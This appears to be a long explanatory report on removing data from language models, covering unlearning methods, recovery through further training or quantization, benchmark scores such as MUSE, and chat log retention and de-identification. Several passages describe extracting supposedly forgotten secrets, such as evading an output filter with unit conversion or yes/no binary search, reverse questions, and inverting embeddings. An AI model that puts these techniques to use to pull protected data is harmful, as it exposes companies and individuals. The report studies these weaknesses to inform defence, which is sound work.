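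For the furnace, the program could remove either the alarm setting or the 25-degree rule from the model. The better choice depends on what competitors already know, which the program doesn't measure. If the furnace's maker publishes the rule in its manual, removing the rule achieves nothing, and the company has to remove the alarm setting instead. The method also protects only against chains that the search finds.

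### Altering the model instead of retraining it

Because retraining is so expensive, most unlearning methods for language models adjust the finished model. The basic technique, gradient ascent, reverses ordinary training by raising the loss on the forget set. Used alone, it quickly ruins the model, so developers usually combine it with ordinary training on the retain set. The program then minimises

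loss on the retain set − λ × loss on the forget set

where λ determines how strongly the program pushes towards forgetting. A popular variant, negative preference optimization, lowers the probability of the forget set relative to the original model and damages the model more slowly.

Researchers disagree about whether to call gradient ascent removal or suppression. In a survey titled *SoK*, Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025) class it as "removal-intended" because it is meant to reverse what the model learned, but they also review evidence that such methods work more like suppression. Bogen and colleagues class additional training of this kind as suppression because it doesn't guarantee that the information is gone. Ren and colleagues formally define unlearning as making the model's outputs as close as possible to those of a retrained model. By that definition, a model that perfectly hides the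 information has unlearned it, even if the information is still in its parameters.

Unlearning methods often fail to generalise beyond the wording they train on. In *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?*, Paul, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) tried to remove claims from published papers, including some retracted papers. Only the content matters here, since nobody needs to hide who wrote the papers. They wrote several kinds of questions about each claim, split them into two sets, unlearned one set and tested the model on both. In one experiment on computer science papers, OLMo 3's accuracy fell from 94% to 58% on the questions used for unlearning, but only from 89% to 88% on the other questions about the same claims.

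The pattern did not always hold. When the researchers swapped the two sets, accuracy fell more on the questions they had left out than on those they had used. With a Llama model and medical papers, negative preference optimization reduced accuracy from 72% to 27% on the questions used and from 56% to 15% on the others. But the model's score on a broad knowledge test also dropped from 65 to 47, so it had forgotten much more than the claims.

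How a model learned a fact also affects how well it can unlearn it. In *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) trained models on invented biographies. Facts phrased in several ways in the training data were easier to unlearn than facts phrased in only one way. Facts were harder to unlearn if they shared a passage with facts the model was supposed to keep.

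Both findings apply to the manufacturer. The twelve emails state the temperature in different words, which should make it easier to unlearn, even though the variety probably also helped the model learn it. But each email mixes the temperature with information the company wants to keep, such as the shift rota. Wu and colleagues recommend separating such material before training, but a company can do this only if it knows in advance what it will want to delete.

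### Further training

A model can recover information it seemed to have unlearned when its developer later trains it on something else. Yoon, Hong and colleagues demonstrated this in *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) with a model that had learned facts about 200 invented authors. They made the model unlearn ten of these authors until it no longer gave their names when asked, for example, for the full name of the author born in Kuwait City on a certain date. Then they trained it a little more, either on questions asking for other facts about the same ten authors, such as their birthplaces, or on questions asking for the full names of different authors.

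The questions about different authors brought back more of the forgotten names, even though the questions did not contain those names. With one version of gradient ascent, a few training steps on these questions brought names back, while many steps on the questions about the same authors restored nothing. Yoon and colleagues attribute this to sentence structure, because training on similarly built questions changes the parameters in much the same direction as training on the forgotten answers would. In a different test on *Harry Potter* trivia, even "Lorem ipsum" filler text restored about as much as text about the books.

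The new training data in the experiment on authors could not have supplied the missing names, so the parameters must still have held information about them. A model that had never trained on the authors would have had nothing to recover. *When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026) describes similar experiments on image models. Further training on the retain set restored the forgotten data after most approximate unlearning methods, but not in a model retrained without that data.

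This kind of recovery can happen without an attacker. If the manufacturer makes its model unlearn the answer to "What temperature does the coating bake at?" and later trains it on a harmless question about the temperature for enamel, the old answer could return. Yoon and colleagues largely prevented recovery by rewriting the forget set in many different sentence structures before unlearning it. This makes the suppression more robust, but it is still not exact unlearning.

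### Compressing the weights

Even without new training, forgotten content can come back when a developer compresses the model. Companies routinely store each of a model's weights (most of its parameters) with fewer digits so that the model needs less memory. This is called quantization. With N bits per weight, a common method replaces each weight w by

Q(w) = Δ × round(w/Δ), where Δ = (largest absolute weight in the group)/2^(N−1)

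Suppose the largest weight in a group is 0.8 and the developer uses 4 bits. The step Δ is then 0.8/8 = 0.1. If unlearning changed a weight from 0.312 to 0.327, both values round to 0.3, so compression erases the change.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) found in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* that, with unlearning methods that also tried to preserve the model's usefulness, models retained on average 21% of the knowledge they were meant to forget. After compression to 4 bits, they retained 83%. This happens because developers change the weights as little as possible to avoid damaging the model, so the rounding in compression often gives an unlearned weight and its original the same value. Zhang and colleagues reduced the problem by making larger changes to the parts of the model most involved in the forgotten content, but the results depended heavily on the settings.

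Later methods have made forgetting more resistant to compression. In *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation*, Abitante, Pasquali and colleagues (2026) freeze the original model and concentrate the unlearning in a small set of added parameters, where the changes are large enough to survive rounding. *KUDA* (2026), which alters the model's internal representations, reports no consistent recovery after compression. With the method in *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026), compression to 4 bits somewhat increased memorization of forgotten news articles but not of forgotten books.

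Compression can still bring back some of what a model has unlearned. In *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026) report that standard methods left about 13% of a model's knowledge of some BBC articles before compression and 54% after it. To find changes that survive compression, they simulate its rounding during unlearning. In one comparison, a model treated this way knew about as much of the articles after compression as a model treated with the standard method knew before it. The new method was less effective at suppressing exact wording. After compression, the score for repeating the articles' text was 21 with the new method and 25 with the standard method, which had reduced it to 0 before compression.

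Deleted information may remain in a model even if compressing the model by rounding its weights does not restore it. Further training or a better prompt might still do so.

### Comparing the model before and after

Deletion can also expose the very record that somebody wanted to hide. Suppose a company publishes the average pay of a team of twelve as €41,000. One member then withdraws, and the company publishes a new average of €40,000 for the remaining eleven. Neither figure reveals anyone's pay, but together they give

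12 × €41,000 − 11 × €40,000 = €52,000

which is exactly what the departed member earns. The company has unlearned the record perfectly, since the second average is what it would have published if the person had never taken part. Exact unlearning makes a promise about the new result alone and none about someone who also has the old one.

A language model doesn't reveal a deleted email so directly, because training involves chance and millions of parameters change at once. But someone with a copy of the technician's email can measure its loss under the old model and the new one. If the loss has risen much more than for similar emails, the company probably deleted this one. This works even for texts that are easy to predict, because their loss is low under both models. The new model serves as the kind of reference model that a LiRA attacker would otherwise have to train.

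The size of the trace depends on the record and the dataset. Polat and colleagues did not test attacks, but they calculated how deletion changes predictions in ridge regression, a simple method that fits a weighted sum to data. Apart from a correction for the smaller dataset, deleting a record moves the model's prediction for it by

h × r/(1 − h)

Here r is the model's error on the record before deletion, and h, between 0 and 1, measures how strongly the record influences its own prediction. Deleting the record moves the prediction by about 1% of the error if h is 0.01, and by the whole error if h is 0.5. Unusual records tend to have a higher h. For a broader class of simple models, the largest possible change is inversely proportional to the number of records. Neural networks don't satisfy the assumptions behind these results, but in them too, an unusual email in a small company archive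 is probably easier to detect than an ordinary page among billions.

Deleting content can draw attention to it in the same way. If the manufacturer removes all twelve emails, a competitor who kept the old model can calculate how much less probable each of the 64 candidate temperatures is under the new model. The probability of 1,140 °C is likely to have fallen the most, even if the old model ranked it only fourth. The competitor can also infer from the deletion that somebody thought this figure was worth hiding.

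The risk is greatest when anyone can download the model, since the company cannot recall old copies. With a chatbot, the outsider needs to have saved the right outputs before the deletion. A company can make the comparison less informative by retraining once for a large batch of requests, because the difference between the models then reflects many deletions. Bogen and colleagues suggest such batching to reduce cost. Differential privacy gives a firmer limit. If the company trained the old model with a given ε and a δ of 0, and retrains with fresh randomness, having both models can change the odds that a particular email was in the original data by at most a factor of e^ε. This protects the technician's email but, as before, gives much weaker protection to a secret that twelve emails share.

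### Output filters

The easiest response to a leak is to leave the model alone and block the output. An output filter checks each answer before the user sees it, either by searching for listed text or by using another model to recognise forbidden content. The company could switch on a filter for "1,140" the same afternoon, and it would stop the most direct leak.

A user can easily get around it. If the parameters hold the temperature and the model answers questions about the furnace, it could give the temperature as 2,084 °F or in words. A user could also ask whether the temperature is above 1,210 °C, then whether it is above 1,050 °C, and so on, halving the range each time. With 64 candidate temperatures, six correct yes-or-no answers are enough to identify the right one, and none of them has to contain the figure.

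The filter can even leak the secret. A competitor who asks the chatbot to repeat each of the 64 temperatures will notice that it refuses only one. To prevent this, the company would have to block every plausible furnace temperature, including those its own engineers need for other products. A filter that blocks any passage found in the training data can similarly leak identity. Someone who has the technician's email can ask the chatbot to repeat it, and a refusal suggests that the company trained the model on it.

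Bogen and colleagues point out that a filter also has to contain information about whatever it blocks. A filter that blocks pictures of Spiderman must have learned what he looks like, so the system as a whole still holds that information even if the developer removes every such picture from the model's training data. Some suppression methods in the survey by Ren and colleagues go further and store the forbidden data in a separate database, which the system checks before each answer to decide what to withhold. With such a method, the manufacturer would have to store the secrets it wants to protect alongside the chatbot.

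A filter is still useful if outsiders can reach the model only through the company's own service and are unlikely to try very hard to extract the data. It can keep an employee's innocent question from bringing up the temperature while the company prepares a retrained model. But it does not change the model's parameters, so anyone who obtains a copy of the model can run it without the filter. A filter is also unlikely to satisfy a law or court order that requires the company to remove the data from the model.

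## Do unlearning tests measure the removal of a source or of its content?

Suppose the manufacturer runs an approximate unlearning method on the technician's email and wants to know whether it worked. A membership test on the email would check whether the source was removed, while asking the model for the furnace temperature would check whether the content was removed. Unlearning benchmarks often include both kinds of test, and a method can do well on one and fail the other.

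### How MUSE scores unlearning

Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *MUSE*, compared eight unlearning methods on language models with 7 billion parameters, using two collections of text. The first is a set of BBC news articles, which they divided at random into a forget set, a retain set and a hold-out set that no model trains on. In the second, the forget set is the *Harry Potter* novels and the retain set comes from a fan wiki about them. For each collection, they trained an original model on both the forget and retain sets and a retrained model on the retain set alone. They then applied each unlearning method to the original model and compared the result with the retrained one.

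Two of their scores test content. For verbatim memorization, they give the model the opening of each text in the forget set and compare its continuation with the real one:

VerbMem = average of ROUGE-L(model's continuation, true continuation)

ROUGE-L measures how many words two texts share in the same order. If they share c words, and the texts have a and b words, the score is 2c/(a + b), which MUSE reports on a scale from 0 to 100. For knowledge memorization, the researchers had GPT-4 write questions about the forget set, with short answers copied from the text:

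KnowMem = average of ROUGE-L(model's answer, correct answer)

The third score, privacy leakage, tests the source. It uses a membership test called Min-K% Prob, which looks only at the least probable tokens of a text, because a text the model has never seen usually contains a few words that it finds very unlikely. The researchers calculate how well this test separates the forget set from the hold-out set. The AUC in MUSE runs in the opposite direction from the membership results above. An AUC of 0 means that every deleted text looks more familiar to the model than every hold-out text, 1 means that every deleted text looks less familiar, and 0.5 means that the test cannot tell them apart. The score is then

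PrivLeak = (AUC of unlearned model − AUC of retrained model) / AUC of retrained model

On the news articles, the retrained model had an AUC of 0.47 and the original model had an AUC of almost 0, so the original model's PrivLeak is (0 − 0.47)/0.47, or about −100%. If a method raised the AUC to 0.98, PrivLeak would be (0.98 − 0.47)/0.47, or about +109%. A large negative value indicates under-unlearning, which means the model still predicts the deleted texts better than texts it has never seen. A large positive value indicates over-unlearning, which means it predicts them worse. Lee and colleagues count anything between −5% and +5% as success.

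### Less copying, but little protection for the source

Six of the eight methods are gradient ascent and negative preference optimization, each used alone, with ordinary training on the retain set, or with a penalty for changing the model's outputs on the retain set. Task vectors overtrains the model on the forget set, then subtracts the resulting change from the original parameters. "Who's Harry Potter" also overtrains a copy of the model, but uses it only when generating text, to make the tokens that the copy favours less likely.

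The table gives some of the results for the news articles. The last column is the knowledge score on the retain set, which should stay high.

| Model | VerbMem | KnowMem | PrivLeak | Retained knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.4 | 63.9 | −99.8% | 55.2 |
| Retrained | 20.8 | 33.1 | 0% | 55.0 |
| Gradient ascent alone | 0 | 0 | 5.2% | 0 |
| Gradient ascent with retain-set training | 4.9 | 31.0 | 108.1% | 27.3 |
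| Preference optimization with retain-set training | 1.2 | 54.6 | 105.8% | 40.5 |
| Preference optimization with output penalty | 26.9 | 49.0 | −95.8% | 45.4 |
| Task vectors | 57.2 | 66.2 | −99.8% | 55.8 |
| Who's Harry Potter | 19.7 | 21.2 | 109.6% | 28.3 |

Every method except task vectors greatly reduced the copying of text, but Lee and colleagues conclude that only one of the eight avoided severe privacy leakage. This appears to be gradient ascent used on its own, whose PrivLeak of 5.2% on the news articles is just outside their range for success. It achieved this by damaging the model so badly that the model could no longer answer any questions about the articles it was supposed to keep. On the novels, gradient ascent's PrivLeak was −25%.

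The two content scores can also give different results. Preference optimization with retain-set training almost completely stopped the model from repeating the articles, but the model still answered questions about them nearly as well as before. A company that checked only for copied sentences would have wrongly concluded that the content was gone.

### When a model forgets too much

Over-unlearning protects neither the source nor the content as well as it seems to. Suppose emails that the manufacturer's model has never seen have an average loss of about 3 per token, and the technician's email has a loss of 1. Gradient ascent raises that loss, but the method has no rule for stopping at 3. If the loss reaches 9, someone with a copy of the email can see that its loss is far higher than an ordinary email's, and conclude that the company trained on it and then tried to delete it. Unlike the before-and-after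 comparison described earlier, this requires only the new model and some similar emails.

A tester who looks only for unusually low losses would miss this and report that the deletion worked. Lee and colleagues point out that if the deleted text is a patient's record used to train a diagnostic model, such a trace still links the patient to the disease.

A competitor without the email could exploit the same mistake to learn its content. If the method pushes the probability of "1,140 °C" far below that of the other 63 candidate temperatures, the competitor can identify it by looking for the least likely one. The model's KnowMem score could still be 0, because the model would never give the right answer to a question about the temperature.

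PrivLeak also measures the forget set as a whole, so it can hide what happens to individual records. *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning* (2025) reports that most unlearning methods leaked more when the forget set mixed vulnerable records with well-protected ones than when it was a random sample. *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations* (2024) compares each record's predicted probability of membership before and after unlearning, and questions whether a method is successful if it consistently harms the privacy of a few records. The technician, whose email is full of unusual words, could be one of the people such a method harms.

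### When a perfect score leaves the content in place

The retrained model's PrivLeak is always 0, because the formula compares the model with itself. This is reasonable for a test of whether the source was removed, since the retrained model never trained on the deleted texts. But it could still produce some of their content. Its KnowMem scores were 33.1 for the news articles and 28.9 for the novels, about half those of the original models. Its VerbMem scores were 20.8 and 14.3.

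Some of this knowledge probably came from the retain sets. The fan wiki describes the plots of the novels, and several articles may cover the same news event. As the earlier retraining experiments showed, near-copies and predictable phrasing can also help a model complete text it never saw. Common words and lucky guesses also raise ROUGE-L scores. Lee and colleagues don't report scores for a model trained on neither set, so we can't tell from their results how much each factor contributed.

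*DUSK* (Jeung, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) makes the overlap easier to measure by using invented facts. It spreads profiles of 120 fictional professors over five documents in different styles, such as an interview and a list. Sixty profiles appear in all five documents, and each document also has 12 of its own. One of the documents is the forget set. A perfect method should remove its wording and its 12 unique profiles but keep the 60 shared ones, because the other four documents still contain them. Most of the nine methods tested could remove the wording, but they often failed to remove the unique facts without damaging the shared ones.

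DUSK therefore tests whether a method removes what came only from one source. A method that passed such a test on the technician's email would correctly leave the furnace temperature in the model.

The overlap also affects what a membership test should find. *Less is More* (2026), a study of unlearning, reports PrivLeak alongside a simpler score, |AUC − 0.5|, which treats chance as the ideal. Jeung and colleagues point out that a forget set and a hold-out set can look different even after perfect unlearning, because the retain set shares knowledge with one and not the other. The retrained model may well assign the technician's email a higher probability than an email about some other furnace. The simpler score would count this difference as a leak, and a method could improve its score only by making the email less probable than it would be under a model that never trained on it.

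### The scores of newer methods

Methods published in 2026 do much better on PrivLeak, but their content scores are mixed. *EvoMU* (Batorski and Swoboda, 2026) has a small language model propose unlearning formulas, tests each one, and has the model revise the best. *GROM* (Batorski, Spurek and Swoboda, 2026), published later, is much faster. It calculates a single change to selected layers that makes words distinctive of the forget set less likely while keeping the layers' outputs on the retain set almost the same.

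| Texts and model | VerbMem | KnowMem | PrivLeak | Retained knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News, retrained | 20.8 | 33.3 | 0% | 53.8 |
| News, EvoMU | 18.6 | 51.2 | 4.4% | 48.0 |
| News, GROM | 15.7 | 24.0 | −3.8% | 26.4 |
| Novels, retrained | 14.3 | 28.9 | 0% | 74.5 |
| Novels, EvoMU | 0 | 7.3 | −27.3% | 53.6 |
| Novels, GROM | 2.4 | 36.9 | −0.2% | 65.6 |

On the news articles, EvoMU hid the source well by this measure but left far more knowledge of the content than retraining would. On the novels, it left little knowledge of the content but clear signs that the model had trained on them. GROM came close to 0% on both collections. However, it left more knowledge of the novels than retraining did, and it removed about half of the news model's knowledge of the articles it was supposed to keep.

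Batorski and colleagues also rank the methods by an overall score. Half of the score measures retained knowledge, and the other half averages the results for wording, knowledge and privacy leakage. A method can therefore make up for content that remains in the model by hiding the source better. On the novels, GROM scored 76.2 overall, while SimNPO, a simplified form of negative preference optimization, scored 70.8. But SimNPO scored 0 on both wording and knowledge, so someone who only wanted the novels' content gone might have preferred it.

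That preference would not have held after compression. When the researchers stored the models' weights with 4 bits each, SimNPO's VerbMem score on the novels rose from 0 to 72.5, while GROM's barely changed. On the news articles, compression moved SimNPO's PrivLeak from +73%, which indicates that the deleted articles were suspiciously unfamiliar to the model, to −99.8%, which indicates that they were familiar.

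### Is the membership test reliable?

A PrivLeak close to 0% is only as informative as the membership test behind it. Batorski and Swoboda warn that Min-K% Prob results vary considerably and depend on which texts are in the evaluation sets. They found a PrivLeak of 20.1% for gradient ascent alone on the news articles, whereas Lee and colleagues reported 5.2%. Differences in training may explain part of this gap, but the finding that one method avoided severe leakage does not look robust. The range for success is also narrow. If the retrained model has an AUC of 0.47, a PrivLeak between −5% and +5% corresponds to an AUC between about 0.45 and 0.49 for the unlearned model.

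On some data, the test does not work even before unlearning. *PrivUn* (2026) applied it to Enron emails and found an AUC of 0.436 for the original model and 0.424 for the unlearned one. Both are worse than chance, so the low score after unlearning is not evidence that the method removed anything. The study instead measures whether a model can reconstruct personal details from the emails, which is a test of content. That test is appropriate if the concern is that someone could extract a phone number from the model, but it can't show whether an outsider could tell whose emails the company used.

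A better test of the source would use several attacks. *Underestimated Privacy Risks for Minority Populations in Large Language Model Unlearning* (2024) argues that after effective unlearning, PrivLeak should be small whichever membership attack a tester chooses. *Spectral Unlearning* (2026) combines four. For each attack, it calculates

similarity = 1 − |AUC of unlearned model − AUC of retrained model|

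and then takes the harmonic mean of the four similarities, which gives more weight to low values. If three of the AUCs differ from the retrained model's by 0.02 and the fourth by 0.5, the ordinary average is 0.86 but the harmonic mean is 0.79. This makes it harder for a method to hide one bad result, but the score still covers only the attacks that the researchers included.

### Asking in other words

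Content tests can miss knowledge that a model still has, because they often ask about each fact only once. Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning That Lasts*, asked models about little-known historical facts in 15 phrasings. They also repeated each phrasing after three questions and answers from the retain set, which can encourage a model to answer rather than refuse. They counted a fact as forgotten only if the model failed every time. Compared with asking once, this raised the measured share of facts that unlearned models still knew by up to 43%. On an existing benchmark about famous people, with nine phrasings, the increase was 6% to 28%, depending on the method.

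They also replaced ROUGE-L with a language model that judges whether an answer is correct. ROUGE-L can score a wrong answer far above a correct one. If the reference answer is "The coating bakes at 1,140 °C", the wrong answer "The coating bakes at 1,210 °C" scores 83 because it shares five of its six words with the reference, while the correct answer "1,140" scores only 29. MUSE reduces this problem by using short reference answers, but a correct answer in a full sentence still loses points for its extra words.

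Singh and colleagues' test is a strict test of content. The result is the same whether the model learned a fact from the forget set or from somewhere else. Asking the same question repeatedly also gives a model more chances to guess correctly. If it picked one of the 64 furnace temperatures at random each time, it would name the right one at least once in 30 tries about 38% of the time. Singh and colleagues limited this problem by choosing questions whose answers are specific names, places and dates. A manufacturer could instead compare its model with one that had never seen the temperature.

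### Drawing a finer boundary

A test that only rephrases a question leaves other routes to the same fact unchecked. In *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026) built a test with three types of question. For example, a direct question about the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 asks how many seconds after liftoff it broke apart. A reverse question asks which shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff. An indirect question asks how long into the flight the disaster of January 1986 occurred, without naming the shuttle.

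They applied several unlearning methods using an older set of training questions, then tested the models on both the older questions and their own. With RMU, a method that pushes the model's internal response to the forget set in a random direction, the model retained 4% of the facts according to the older test and 100% according to the new one. With negative preference optimization, the figures were 16% and 96%. Singh and colleagues' method had the smallest gap among the earlier methods, with 0% on the older test and 12% on the new one.

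Reverse questions caused most of the change for these two methods. These questions can reveal a secret even though the person asking has to state the fact. A competitor could ask which product bakes at each of the 64 candidate temperatures and learn the right one by seeing which question returns the name of the coating.

Peleg and colleagues also checked what unlearning had removed by mistake. Before unlearning, the model correctly answered 44% of questions about the shuttle that had nothing to do with the disaster, such as the year of its first flight. With the older training questions, every method reduced this to 16% or less. Some models also had trouble with a question about the letters in the word "Challenger". So a method can damage related knowledge while leaving the targeted fact recoverable.

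When the researchers trained with a broader set of questions, including reverse questions and more examples of what to keep, negative preference optimization left only 12% of the facts, while RMU still left 100%. All these tests measure the removal of content, and the researchers define what a model should forget by listing facts rather than by retraining without particular documents. Such tests suit the manufacturer, which can list the facts it wants removed, but not the technician, who wants to hide the source.

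### Looking inside the model

Two models can give the same answers but process their inputs differently. *Erased, but Not Gone* (Yong, Ong and Chan, 2026) examined this with image classifiers that had to forget one kind of object. The study retrained ten models without images of that object, then scored from 0 to 1 how closely an unlearned model's internal representations of the images resembled those of the retrained models. Another retrained model scored 0.800. An unlearning method called SCRUB made the classifier fail on every image of the forgotten object, but the classifier scored only 0.517. It had scored 0.580 before unlearning, so by this measure SCRUB moved its representations further from those of the retrained models.

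A difference in representations shows that the method failed to reproduce retraining, but not that anyone can identify or reconstruct a training image. The comparison therefore doesn't directly test the removal of either the source or the content. Yong and colleagues found that models with such differences could relearn the forgotten object faster, and they caution that a close match would not prove complete forgetting. Whether the results carry over to large language models is unknown.

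Dolgova, Sanyal and Stich (2026), in *Do Unlearning Algorithms Learn the Right Features?*, explain why matching a retrained model can be difficult. Suppose a classifier can rely on an easy clue or a more complicated one, and a few training records contradict the complicated clue strongly enough to make it useless. The original model learns only the easy clue. Once those records are deleted, the complicated clue becomes useful and a retrained model learns it. To match the retrained model, an unlearning method would have to teach the original model something new, not just erase what it had learned.

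They also prove that if two models give identical outputs but use different features, a single step of further training can make their outputs diverge. In an experiment, they removed 20% of an image classifier's training data and then adapted the resulting models to recognise flowers. The retrained model reached an accuracy of 90.3%, while models from eight unlearning methods ranged from 75.5% to 89.7%. Methods that missed more of the retrained model's features generally did worse.

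### The case for retraining as the standard

Retraining remains the best standard for the technician's request. Comparing a method with a retrained model penalises forgetting too much as well as too little, but not keeping what the model could have learned from other emails. A list of questions can't do either, because it covers only the facts that somebody thought to include. Yong and colleagues recommend using several retrained models, since they differ slightly by chance. They treat retraining as a reference for benchmarks rather than a rule for every kind of unlearning.

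The same standard can work for the manufacturer if the reference model is trained without any document that reveals the temperature. *OpenUnlearning* (2025) uses a similar idea to evaluate the tests. It trains 30 models with the knowledge in a forget set and 30 without it, and checks how well each score distinguishes the two groups. A score that did this well would detect the source if the second group lacked only the technician's email, and the content if that group lacked every mention of the temperature.

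A company with a real deletion request usually has no retrained model to compare with, and if it had one, it could use that model instead. It can choose a method that performed well against retraining in a benchmark, but it has to check its own result in other ways. For the temperature, it could ask the model direct, reverse and indirect questions and see whether the true figure ranks unusually high or low among the 64 candidates. For the technician's email, it could compare the email's loss with that of similar emails it had kept out of training.

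## What do chat logs still reveal once the names are removed?

Even if the manufacturer removes the furnace temperature from its own model, its employees may type the figure into another company's. Suppose the technician asks a commercial chatbot why the furnace keeps drifting below 1,140 °C. The chatbot's provider now has a copy of the question and may keep it for a while to check for misuse. Providers can remove users' names before studying or sharing such copies, which hides who asked but usually leaves the text of the question readable, including details like the temperature.

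### What a log holds, and for how long

A monitoring log is a record of prompts, outputs, actions or classifier scores that a provider keeps to detect misuse or faults. A classifier is a program that scores each conversation, for example for signs that the user is planning a cyberattack. If the score is high, an employee of the provider may read the conversation. The entry for the technician's question might contain the question, the answer, the account, the time, the network address and the scores. If the chatbot can open files, the log may also hold what it found in them, which could be far more confidential than the question.

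In a lawsuit over ChatGPT, a group of publishers that includes the New York Times states that the chatbot's provider, OpenAI, stores conversations in searchable tables for 30 days and then deletes or compresses them (News Plaintiffs, 2026). OpenAI told the court that even conversations marked for deletion stay available for 30 days. In its first objection in the case, OpenAI (2025) explained that after compression it can search only a little information about each conversation, such as its date. Compressed conversations are harder to search but still not confidential, because OpenAI can decompress them.

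A court can override a provider's usual deletion schedule, so a user who deletes a chat cannot be sure when the text will disappear. In May 2025 the judge handling evidence in the case ordered OpenAI to preserve all the ChatGPT output it would otherwise have deleted. The News Plaintiffs accuse OpenAI of deleting conversations anyway.

The type of account matters too. According to the News Plaintiffs, OpenAI told the court that it does not control the logs of ChatGPT's enterprise version, so the technician's question could be handled differently if it came from a personal account. Some providers also offer business customers zero-retention contracts, under which they don't keep prompts and outputs after the model has answered. There is then no log that could reveal the author or the temperature, but the provider also loses a way to notice misuse that only becomes visible over many conversations.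 If a provider instead trains later models on its users' conversations, those models could memorize the technician's question.

### Removing the names from one entry

A simple de-identification program might change the technician's entry as follows.

| Part of the entry | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Account | Eva Lind, user 58213 | Removed |
| Network address | The factory's internet address | Removed |
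| Question | "Eva Lind here, night shift. Why does our coating furnace drop below 1,140 °C when the door opens?" | "[Name] here, night shift. Why does our coating furnace drop below 1,140 °C when the door opens?" |
| Answer | Suggests a worn door seal and a new sensor rated well above 1,140 °C | Unchanged |
| Misuse score | 0.01 | Unchanged |

The program has removed the names as intended, but the temperature still appears twice because the chatbot repeated it. A competitor who recognises the coating process from the question also learns that the furnace has a faulty door.

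In its updated objection, OpenAI (2025) describes the same limit in its own process, which removes names, contact details and numeric identifiers. OpenAI did not design the process to remove private information that doesn't directly identify anyone, such as source code, trading strategies or medical details. A program that looks for numeric identifiers might remove the temperature "1,140" by mistake, but the manufacturer can hardly rely on that. To remove it on purpose, somebody has to know that it is secret, which is as hard in a log as in training data. It is probably harder for a chatbot provider, which has no list of the secrets of all the companies whose employees use its product.

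### Storing numbers instead of text

A provider could delete the text of a chat and keep only an embedding of it. An embedding is a list of numbers, often a thousand or more, that a model calculates from a text. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists, so the provider could still search for conversations that resemble a known case of misuse. But a computer may be able to recover details of the text, such as a temperature, from the embedding, even though a person couldn't read them from the numbers.

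The usual measure of how similar two embeddings u and v are is

similarity = (u · v) / (‖u‖ × ‖v‖)

where u · v is the sum of the products of their matching numbers, and ‖u‖ and ‖v‖ are their lengths. The similarity is 1 if the lists point in exactly the same direction. Suppose a competitor obtains the embedding of "The coating bakes at 1,140 °C" and has access to the model that produced it. The competitor can embed the same sentence with each of the 64 candidate temperatures. The correct one gives a similarity of 1, apart from rounding, and the others will normally give slightly less. After 64 quick calculations the competitor has the temperature, without firing a single furnace.

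A real attacker would rarely know the rest of the sentence, and different wording can affect the similarity more than changing 1,140 to 1,150. But the attacker can also search for the wording by changing one word at a time and keeping each change that raises the similarity. The attacker can also train a second model to turn embeddings back into text, using as many training examples as needed, made by embedding other texts. Short texts are more exposed than long ones because their embeddings are usually the same length.

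Adding noise to the stored numbers makes the text harder to recover, but it makes the embeddings less useful for finding similar conversations. Keeping the embedding model private prevents the simplest version of the attack. Without strong evidence that recovery fails, the manufacturer should treat an embedding of its secret as a copy of the secret. The embedding can also preserve clues to the author that were in the text, such as a mention of the night shift.

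### Finding the author again

De-identification can also fail to hide the author. OpenAI's updated objection cites a case from August 2006, when AOL released the search queries of 650,000 users without their names. Two New York Times reporters identified one of the users from her searches.

The technician's entry contains similar clues. Suppose the manufacturer has 400 employees, 30 of them work with furnaces, and six of those 30 work nights. If only one of the six was on duty when the door seal failed, a manager with the shift rota can identify the technician from a question that contains no name. A competitor without the rota cannot narrow the list nearly as much. Several questions from the same account would give both of them more clues, so a provider that removes account names but keeps each user's conversations together protects users less than one that also separates the conversations.

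A language model with web access can do this kind of detective work without a human having to read anything. It can list the clues in a conversation, search for people who fit them, and compare the candidates. Jiang and colleagues' attack on hospital notes used only six attributes of each patient, but a model that reads the whole text can also use the other clues. It still needs something to match them against, so a technician who has never put anything about the job online is harder to find than a scientist who describes an unusual experiment and has published a paper about it.

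The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which promotes consistent application of the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, reaches a similar view in its *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026). It notes that most known re-identification techniques already run on ordinary computers, and it expects AI agents to reduce the time and cost further. Gathering scattered information about a person often took much of that time and money, and agents may make it faster and cheaper when the sources are public.

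Re-identification can harm the manufacturer as well as the technician. A temperature from an unknown factory is of limited use to a competitor, who can't tell whether that factory makes good coatings. The temperature becomes much more useful if the competitor traces the question to the technician and learns that the technician works for the market leader. In this case, removing the technician's name gives the temperature some protection, but only until somebody recognises the process.

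### The European tests for anonymity

The GDPR does not apply to anonymous data, so a company that can show its logs are anonymous may use and share them much more freely. The EDPB's draft guidelines explain how to check whether data is anonymous. The EDPB adopted the draft on 7 July 2026 for public consultation, which ran until 30 October according to its consultation page, and has not yet published a final version.

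The EDPB considers data anonymous if it does not relate to a natural person (a human being, not a company) or if nobody can identify the person it relates to. Someone can be identified without a name if they can be distinguished from others in a way that makes it possible to treat them differently.

Whether a log entry is personal data can depend on who holds it. The technician's entry may be personal data for the manager who has the shift rota but anonymous for a competitor who doesn't. An organisation can assess each likely holder separately, or take the simpler, more cautious route of ignoring the differences between them. It must consider what holders already know and what they could reasonably find out, including by hiring somebody.

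The guidelines set out three tests for harder cases. The guidelines use "record" to mean everything in a dataset known to relate to one individual, so several conversations from the technician's account would form a single record.

Data passes the "no record isolation" test if it contains no combination of attributes that is unique to one person. In one of the EDPB's examples, a street has many people in black suits and many people with dogs, but only one person in a black suit with a dog. Long conversations are likely to fail this test, because each additional detail about the user makes the combination more likely to be unique.

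Records pass the "no linkage" test if nobody can join them to outside information in a way that would allow identification, according to the law firm Sidley's summary in *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation*. A match can count even if it is only probable. The technician's entry would fail if the shift rota were available and showed who was on duty that night.

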